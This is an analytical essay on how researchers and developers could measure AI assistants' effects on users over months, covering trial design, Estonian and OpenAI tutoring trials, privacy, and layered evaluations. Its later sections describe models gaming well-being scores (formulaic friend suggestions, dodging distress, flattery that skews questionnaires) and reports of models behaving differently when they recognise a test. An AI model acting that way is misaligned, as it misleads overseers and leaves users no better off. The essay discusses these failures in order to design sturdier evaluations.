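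A developer may replace the model in the middle of a six-month trial. If the researchers can get a fixed version for the whole period, they will know exactly what they tested, but it may be out of date by the time they publish. They can instead test the service as users get it, updates included, but the result then describes a few months of a changing product. Recording the version used in every session and updating both groups on the same day at least prevents an update from looking like a difference between groups. Having people start in different months also helps, because some will then have used each version for longer than others.

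**Awareness of being watched.** People who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people using one on their own schedule, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. If both groups have the same logging and questionnaires, much of this effect should cancel out when researchers compare the groups. It won't cancel out if monitoring affects one group more, for example because students with a chatbot stop asking it for finished essays. A third group with the chatbot but no logging or questionnaires until the end would show how much the monitoring matters. The results also may not apply to people who refuse to take part because of the monitoring.

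### OpenAI's study-mode trial

Some of these problems appeared even in a short trial. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated search summaries switched off. Two other groups used study mode, a ChatGPT setting that uses instructions written with teachers to make the model guide students with questions and checks rather than just answer. These two groups had different variants of study mode and swapped them between subjects. The study periods before each exam were nominally 40 minutes long.

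In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group, equivalent to scoring 69 points if the comparison group averaged 60. In neuroscience, they scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Technical problems had reduced the time some of them spent studying.

OpenAI reported intention-to-treat effects, which include students who had trouble getting started or barely used the tool. If a trial split 300 students equally into three groups, comparing the two study-mode groups together against the third would give 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.34 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for the quizzes students took beforehand. The neuroscience result therefore doesn't show that study mode had no effect.

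The comparison also leaves out ordinary ChatGPT, which many students would otherwise use, and the exams came soon after the study periods. OpenAI describes the results as early and concludes that what matters is whether the gains last.

### The Estonian trial

To find out, OpenAI developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite combines several kinds of record:

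| Part of the suite | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Set how the model teaches |
| Interaction classifiers | Find moments of learning in chats and label features such as error correction |
| Quality graders | Score whether the learner reached their goal and how well the model taught |
| Longitudinal graders | Follow changes in the same learner's engagement, persistence and planning |
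| Standardised tests and questionnaires | Measure skills such as memory, creativity and critical thinking before, during and after access |

It can also take in exam scores, attendance and classroom observations where a school supplies them.

Most of these measures come from chats, so a trial can use them to compare two versions of an app, but not to compare students who have the app with students who don't. A student who gives up on the app and finishes the homework in ordinary ChatGPT may look as if they have stopped working. A student might also learn to persist in conversations with the app and still give up quickly when working on paper. The exams and standardised tests measure benefit better because researchers can give them to everyone in the trial.

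OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was studying the suite over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. That is roughly the number with access to the app; slides by Visak (2026) give the size of the research study as more than 9,000 students. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study of the programme, describes a randomised trial, led by the University of Tartu with Stanford and OpenAI, that combines chat logs with standardised tests and tracks motivation, persistence and learning strategies. The app opened to all students in the two grades in late January 2026, several months later than planned, because schools first needed a legal basis for using AI in lessons. After that, a trial among those students could no longer randomise access to the app, though it could still randomise encouragement to use it or the version students received.

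The app runs on ChatGPT but normally asks questions before it helps. Researchers check it against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it when it falls short. Adjusting it is sensible for a school service, but students may have had a noticeably different tutor in May than in March. Visak compared the work to "building a plane while it's flying" in an interview with Thian, in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

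Take-up has been lower than the programme hoped. By May 2026, 19,674 students had been invited, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29% of those invited) were using the app in a month, according to Visak. If the app raised scores by 0.2 SD for those monthly users and did nothing for the rest, the average gain among all invited students would be about 0.06 SD. A trial that assigned students individually would need about 4,660 per group to detect that gain, assuming nobody in the comparison group used the app. If Estonia had instead split its 154 schools into two equal groups and tested 100 students in each school, with an ICC of 0.15, the smallest average effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.18 SD. With the same take-up, users would have to gain 0.62 SD to produce that average.

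Schools also differed in how well they managed the introduction. A student who interviewed people at five of them found that at some, nobody knew how to create an account (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru*, 2026). Such differences tend to make results vary more between schools, so a trial needs more schools.

Many students had an alternative they liked better. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial AI tools for schoolwork before the programme. In a survey of 182 students, satisfaction with the app averaged 3.07 out of 5. Some praised it for not giving the answer away, while others complained that it asked too many questions or that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Like the Harvard physics students, those who complained may have disliked the feature meant to help them learn. Their complaints still show why researchers need to know what students use when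 they leave the app.

No results on learning had come out by November 2026. OpenAI's report that month on its education partnerships contained no measured learning outcomes, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). OpenAI's report warns that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. In Visak's timetable, interim results are due in the 2026/27 school year and the impact study's results in 2027/28. The hoped-for effects listed in an earlier presentation by Visak (2025) include better subject knowledge and fewer students leaving upper secondary school early. Schools record departures anyway, so researchers could measure them even for students who stopped answering questionnaires.

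### Data, privacy and duty of care

OpenAI supplies the model behind the Estonian app, helped develop the measuring tools and is a partner in the trial. University researchers lead the study, which gives some protection against a company choosing which results to publish. A contract that lets the researchers keep the data they need and publish whatever they find would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's November report recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse.

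Estonian law treats a student's conversations with AI as private correspondence. Teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent, and the data stay in Europe. Visak told Thian that people are still debating whether researchers may ethically use the conversations at all. Students often treat chatbots like diaries, mixing homework with personal matters. Removing names from the accounts doesn't make such text anonymous, because a student may mention a friend, an illness or a village.

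A study over months also needs a key that links each student's chats to their test results. A university office separate from both the developer and the analysts could hold this key and give the analysts only the measures they need. A risk assessment by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, commissioned and summarised by AI Leap, lists 12 risks, including a data breach and the risk that schools may lack the means to meet their own legal duties to protect students who use the app.

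Privacy can conflict with the duty to help someone in danger. If a student writes about suicide, a researcher who receives anonymous logs three months later can do nothing. The Estonian app is designed to recognise warning signs and direct students to local support services, which protects privacy but works only if the software detects the signs. A trial with vulnerable adults could ask participants beforehand whether a trained person may contact them in an emergency and tell them how often anyone checks the conversations.

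Researchers must also decide in advance when to stop a trial. In a randomised university trial by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, listed by Stanford SCALE, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. A committee independent of the developer could review results during a trial and end it if the harm is clear. But checking five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so the early checks need a stricter threshold. If the trial does end early, students who fell behind should get extra teaching before their grades become final.

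## Using long-term evidence to evaluate a model

A developer usually has only weeks to decide whether to release a new model, so it can't run a six-month trial of each one. But a few long trials can show which of its quicker tests predict whether a model benefits users over months. Current quick tests cover only part of what developers say they want their assistants to do for people.

### Developers' aims and current tests

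In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes they will subscribe "for the long haul".

Recommender systems choose what people see in online feeds. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms using these systems moved from counting clicks to tracking whether users stayed for the long term, which they treated as a sign of satisfaction. Optimising for this measure often failed to reduce problems such as addiction, and sometimes made them worse. Daily visits to an assistant could likewise be a sign of dependence.

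Anthropic's aims come closer to user benefit as defined here. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

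To approximate endorsement on reflection, a trial could ask users at the start which skills they want to keep, test those skills without the AI six months later, and show each person their results. Users who learn that their unaided writing got worse but are still content with how they used the assistant have come fairly close to endorsing their reliance on it.

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations based on difficult examples from real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The score is the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A separate set for users under 18 has six categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI had introduced a test of emotional reliance with an update to GPT-5, using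 language models to grade whether replies broke its policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes user well-being among the company's standard evaluations. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to its predecessor, Opus 5, on mental health and child safety. The mental health tests in another Anthropic card cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic also tests for sycophancy as part of its work on user well-being.

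These tests check for serious dangers, and a bad reply to someone in crisis could lead to a death. But a model could pass all of them while its users slowly became worse writers or saw less of their friends. Nobody can estimate a model's total harm from the scores either, because OpenAI picked unusually hard cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

### Measures, data and training

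In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues say that to do better, researchers would need measures of how people change as they use a model, datasets that follow the same people for a long time, and training methods that use both.

The main example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity about the subject if it happens within one conversation, but it may mean that the person is in trouble if it is spread over ten weekly sessions. The two records can contain about the same amount of text, so a model or grader that ignores dates could treat them alike. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by also testing GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

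Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that combine established questionnaires with estimates from what people type, and that borrow methods from the mathematics of changing systems. Suppose a user's estimated loneliness over five weeks is 40, 41, 43, 47 and 55. The weekly increases are 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, so the user is getting lonelier at an increasing rate. Another user who scores 55 every week is lonelier on average but stable. An alarm based only on the latest score would rate the two cases as equally urgent.

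Relying on text can also lead to missed symptoms, because a person may have a symptom and never mention it. Many existing scales were developed in Western countries and may not suit users elsewhere.

Data on long-term use is hard to get because companies own most of the records. Some projects ask people to donate their chats instead. Donated chats show how people behave in ordinary life, but they can't show what caused a change, and the donors may differ from other users. A record is most useful for measuring benefit if it also includes the person's later outcomes.

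Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could use long-term data in training by collecting preferences over longer periods, or by rewarding a model when its users' messages show fewer signs of lost skill. Developers could also change a model's instructions during use when a measure crosses a danger threshold. The paper sets out a research programme and does not report a model trained in any of these ways. Denton and colleagues add that long-term evidence usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences its training.

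Training on long-term evidence is the riskiest use to attempt early, because an error in the measure changes how the assistant treats everyone who uses it. If a researcher uses a poor measure only to evaluate a model, the result is a wrong conclusion that a later study can correct.

### Four layers of tests

A developer could organise its tests of a model's alignment in layers of increasing cost.

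| Layer | Procedure | Time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded transcripts | Two versions answer the same stored conversations, and people or AI models score the replies | Hours | Whether the versions behave differently |
| Simulated users | AI models play users who come back for many sessions | Days | Whether a behaviour grows as the history gets longer |
| Short human trial | Researchers randomly assign people to a version for a few weeks | Weeks | First reactions, and large harms that appear early |
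| Long panel | Researchers randomly assign people to a version and measure them repeatedly for months | Months | Which version leaves people better off |

A developer would put every proposed change through the three cheaper layers and test only a few in a long panel. Suppose the developer considers 100 changes in a year, 10 of which would harm users, and each layer catches half of the harmful changes that reach it but wrongly rejects a tenth of the harmless ones. About 67 changes get through all three layers, and only one or two of those are harmful. The layers also reject about 24 harmless changes.

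This result assumes that the layers miss harmful changes independently of one another. If all three give higher scores for a pleasant manner, they will tend to miss the same changes. In the worst case, the transcript test catches five harmful changes, the other two layers miss the remaining five, and those five reach the public. The layers therefore need to measure different things. For example, a short trial that collects only ratings adds little to a transcript test whose graders learned from ratings.

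A developer can also use the long panel to check whether the cheaper layers rank versions in the right order. Five versions make ten pairs. If a transcript test orders eight of those pairs the same way as the panel, the match could be chance, because a random ranking would match the panel on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. The developer would need several panels before relying on the test.

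The panel can also rank versions in the wrong order. If two versions differ by 0.05 SD and each has 1,000 users in the panel, this will happen by chance about 13% of the time. Even a perfect transcript test would then seem wrong on some pairs, so researchers should check the test mainly on pairs that the panel clearly separates.

The panel should include some versions that a cheaper layer of evaluation ranked badly. If the developer tests only versions that passed, it will find harmful changes that slipped through but never good ones that it rejected. It could include a version that graders found too blunt, or one that made students work too hard, but it can't ethically give people an assistant that mishandles suicidal users for the sake of a comparison.

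### What current benchmarks leave unchecked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so it belongs to the layer that takes the fewest resources. Most benchmarks for AI tutors use short, isolated exchanges. *LongTutor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses expert-annotated records of real students' learning. A model has to find the relevant evidence in a student's history, diagnose what the student knows, and choose what to teach next.

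Models were good at finding evidence but struggled to use a long history for diagnosis and teaching. For example, a model might find that a student got 1/2 + 1/3 wrong in March and 1/4 + 1/5 wrong in May without working out that the student adds the denominators. A test of single replies would not reveal this weakness, which matters more the longer a student uses the tutor.

LongTutor measures what a model does with a student's records. Its abstract doesn't mention any check of whether students learn more from the models that score higher. Researchers could check this by building otherwise identical tutors on several models with different scores, randomly assigning students to them, and giving everyone the same exam at the end of term.

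The descriptions of OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests don't mention a comparison with users' later well-being either. The tests are based on policies and expert judgement. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped OpenAI write scoring rules for complex conversations about health and distress. Relying on expert judgement is reasonable when a user is in immediate danger, because clinicians know a good deal about what to say and it would be wrong to test responses they advise against. Experts know much less about whether a friendly assistant will leave someone more isolated after six months.

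One four-week trial, by Kirk and colleagues, in effect compared a benchmark with outcomes in people. Warm models had higher sycophancy scores than cold ones, but their effects on people's health did not measurably differ. A developer who had used the sycophancy scores to predict users' health over those weeks would have been wrong. The scores may still predict other outcomes, such as whether people apologise after a quarrel, or health over a longer period.

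### Simulated users

To simulate a user, researchers give a language model a description of a person, such as a 19-year-old student who has moved to a new city and wants to make friends. The model writes that person's messages to the assistant. After each session, a program moves the date forward, adds an event (the student joins a climbing club, or fails an exam) and starts the next session. Researchers can run thousands of simulated users at once, some of them in serious distress, without putting a real person at risk.

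Mitchell and colleagues list several faults of current simulations:

- Most cover only a few sessions. Over longer periods, the number of ways a life could go multiplies and the simulated events become unrealistic.
- Models given a demographic profile may fall back on stereotypes.
- It is hard to keep a simulated person recognisably the same while letting their circumstances change.
- Simulations can't reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the model's training data.

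Some of the studies behind this list date from 2024, and today's models are probably better at playing a consistent character. Greater ability doesn't solve the last problem so easily, because if nobody has measured the effects of six months with a warm assistant, the responses of a model playing the user will be guesses. A model trained on many worried articles about chatbots may portray users who become lonely, and researchers would learn only what the articles claimed.

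Simulations give more reliable evidence about the assistant than about the simulated person. If an assistant agrees with users more often in session 30 than in session 1, its behaviour has really changed, even though the messages that produced the change were artificial.

Researchers can also test a simulator against a finished trial. In the four-week trial, the warm models lost much of their early lead in engagement ratings. A simulator that doesn't reproduce this decline is missing something that happens to real people. One that does may have the published result in its training data, so it would be fairer for researchers to register the simulator's prediction while a trial is still running.

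### A warmer assistant

Suppose a developer wants to make its assistant warmer because a trial version gets 5% more thumbs-up. Before testing the trial version further, the developer writes down what result at each layer would stop the release. All the numbers below are invented.

| Layer | Result for the warmer version | Result that would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Graded transcripts | Sides with users who are in the wrong in 9% of cases, up from 8% | A rise of more than 2 percentage points |
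| Simulated users | By session 30, suggests seeing a friend in 31% of suitable moments, compared with 38% for the current version | A gap of more than 10 percentage points |
| Four-week trial, 2,000 people per group | Loneliness higher by 0.02 SD (interval −0.04 to 0.08) | An interval entirely above zero |
| Six-month panel, 8,000 people per group | Loneliness higher by 0.06 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.09) | An interval that includes an increase of 0.05 SD or more |

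The developer's first attempt failed on the transcripts because it sided with users 15% of the time when they were in the wrong. Training for warmth had also made it more agreeable. The developer retrained it to stay friendly but disagree when necessary, which lowered the figure to 9%.

In the first simulated session, both versions suggested seeing a friend about equally often, but over 30 sessions the warmer one did so less and less. The difference was within the limit, so the developer continued testing, but added a question about time spent with friends to both human trials.

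In the four-week trial, people liked the warmer version more and were not detectably lonelier. The trial ruled out an increase in loneliness of more than about 0.08 SD over four weeks, but it was not large enough to rule out smaller increases.

The developer stops the release unless the six-month panel rules out harm above a stated size. This is stricter than the rule for the four-week trial, where the developer stops the release only if the trial shows harm, so almost any model would pass a small or sloppy trial. The stricter rule gives the developer a reason to recruit enough people. If the model has no true effect, the panel needs about 6,300 people per group for the model to have an 80% chance of passing.

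The warmer version fails. Its users also report seeing friends less, yet they rate it more highly than users of the current version rate theirs. The 0.06 SD increase in loneliness is too small to matter for any one person. But if loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of people are at risk, a shift of that size puts about 11 more people per thousand in the at-risk range, or about 110,000 among ten million users. Without a rule written in advance, the developer would be tempted to dismiss the increase as too small to matter.

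An average can also hide a larger effect on people who were lonely to begin with. If they make up 15% of the panel, there are 1,200 of them in each group, and the interval for their result is about 0.16 SD wide. The developer should therefore recruit additional lonely participants from the start.

Because of this result, the developer will not make the warmer version the default, but it still has to decide whether to offer that version as an option, with the finding explained, to adults who prefer it. The simulations detected a relevant change that the four-week trial missed. One case is too little to rely on, but if this happens with several other changes, the developer should tighten the limit for simulated users so that it can catch the next such change in days.

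### New models arrive before a trial ends

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed in early September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. A six-month trial that began with the release of Fable 5 would have ended in December, after the model had been replaced twice. Critics could fairly question the use of learning then whether Fable 5 was good for people.

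The best way to keep long-term evidence relevant as models change is to test behaviours that recur from one model to the next. Flattery, warmth, giving answers instead of hints, and ending each reply with an offer to continue all predate current models and will probably continue in later ones. If a trial randomly varies one of these behaviours, its result isn't limited to one version of a model. Random assignment also deals with the problem, raised by Denton and colleagues, that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour when so much else is going on in users' lives.

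A developer could then use the results of long trials to forecast a new model's effects from a quick test. Suppose trials have found that students' unaided writing scores fall by 0.02 SD after six months for each 10-percentage-point increase in how often an assistant writes their whole essay without being asked. If a transcript test shows that a new model does this 15 points more often than the old one, the developer can forecast a loss of 0.03 SD without waiting for another six-month trial.

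This reply works well for small changes to a familiar product, but less well when the effect of a behaviour depends on the rest of the model. In the Turkish trial, for example, a more accurate model than GPT Base might have done either more or less harm to learning. The developer would have to repeat the trial every so often to check whether the 0.02 SD figure still held.

The reply mostly fails for new kinds of product. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents meant to handle everything. A person who leaves errands and correspondence to such an agent may hardly talk to it, so trials of how a chatbot talks provide little evidence about what happens to that person over a year.

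### Gaming a well-being score

If a developer uses a score to decide which versions to release, the developer has a reason to raise that score by any means. In the invented example, the developer could train directly on how often the assistant suggests seeing a friend. The assistant might then end every reply with "Why not call a friend?" and score 100% without affecting anyone's social life.

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' training proposals are especially likely to reward a model for improving its measured results without helping users. If a model earns rewards when users' messages show fewer signs of distress, it may learn to help people, but it could also earn those rewards by changing the subject whenever somebody sounds unhappy.

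Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to have shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the models' behaviour. Transcripts and simulated users are the layers most exposed to the problem, because their situations are invented.

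Choosing the version of a model with the highest score can inflate that score, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions that are equally good for users, and each score has a standard error of 0.03 SD. The highest score will be about 0.046 SD above the true value on average, by luck alone. Testing the chosen version again on new people gives a score without this bias.

The main defence against misleading results is to keep the outcomes that matter out of training and measure them where the assistant can't act. For example, an assistant can raise a student's mark in a supervised essay only by helping the student to write better, or at least to write better in exams. Questionnaires give weaker protection, because an assistant that keeps telling people how well they are doing could change their answers about their well-being without changing much else in their lives.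 Records of time spent with others, or reports from friends who have agreed to take part, would help to show whether more than their answers had changed.

Long panels are also hard to game because a developer gets results from them only a few times a year, whereas it can optimise against a transcript test thousands of times a day. The faster tests don't have this protection, and a developer will keep optimising against them as long as it uses them to choose which models go forward. The developer therefore needs a set of transcripts that nobody trains on, and has to replace them once scores on them rise without a matching change in panel results.

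### Developers grading their own products

Companies earn more when people keep using and paying for their assistants, and the same companies choose which outcomes to measure, run the tests and decide what to publish. OpenAI writes that its goals are aligned with its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. This is true of many users, but a warmer assistant that left people slightly lonelier might also sell more subscriptions, and then the company's interests would conflict with its users'.

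Companies can also publish wrong scores by honest mistake. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original run. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, since its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. It reruns some older models on the new tests, which allows a comparison over a generation or two, but an outsider can't simply compare the published scores to see whether ChatGPT has been getting better for people over the years.

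A developer could hand the long-term panel to an outside group, which would choose which outcomes to measure, publicly register the stopping rule and publish the result whatever it was. The developer could still run the cheaper tests itself. If it tuned them to make its products look good, the panel results would show that they ranked versions in the wrong order. The outside group therefore doesn't need to check every test, as long as it controls the panel, whose results the other tests are meant to predict.

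Outside researchers can run some long-term studies without a developer's permission. Kirk and colleagues used a model with openly available weights, and Zhao and colleagues blocked AI services in participants' browsers. Neither approach lets researchers compare the versions a company is choosing between before a release. That comparison requires access to the unreleased versions, random assignment of users within the product and, with users' consent, the company's records. Researchers can get these only if developers cooperate or a regulator requires them to.
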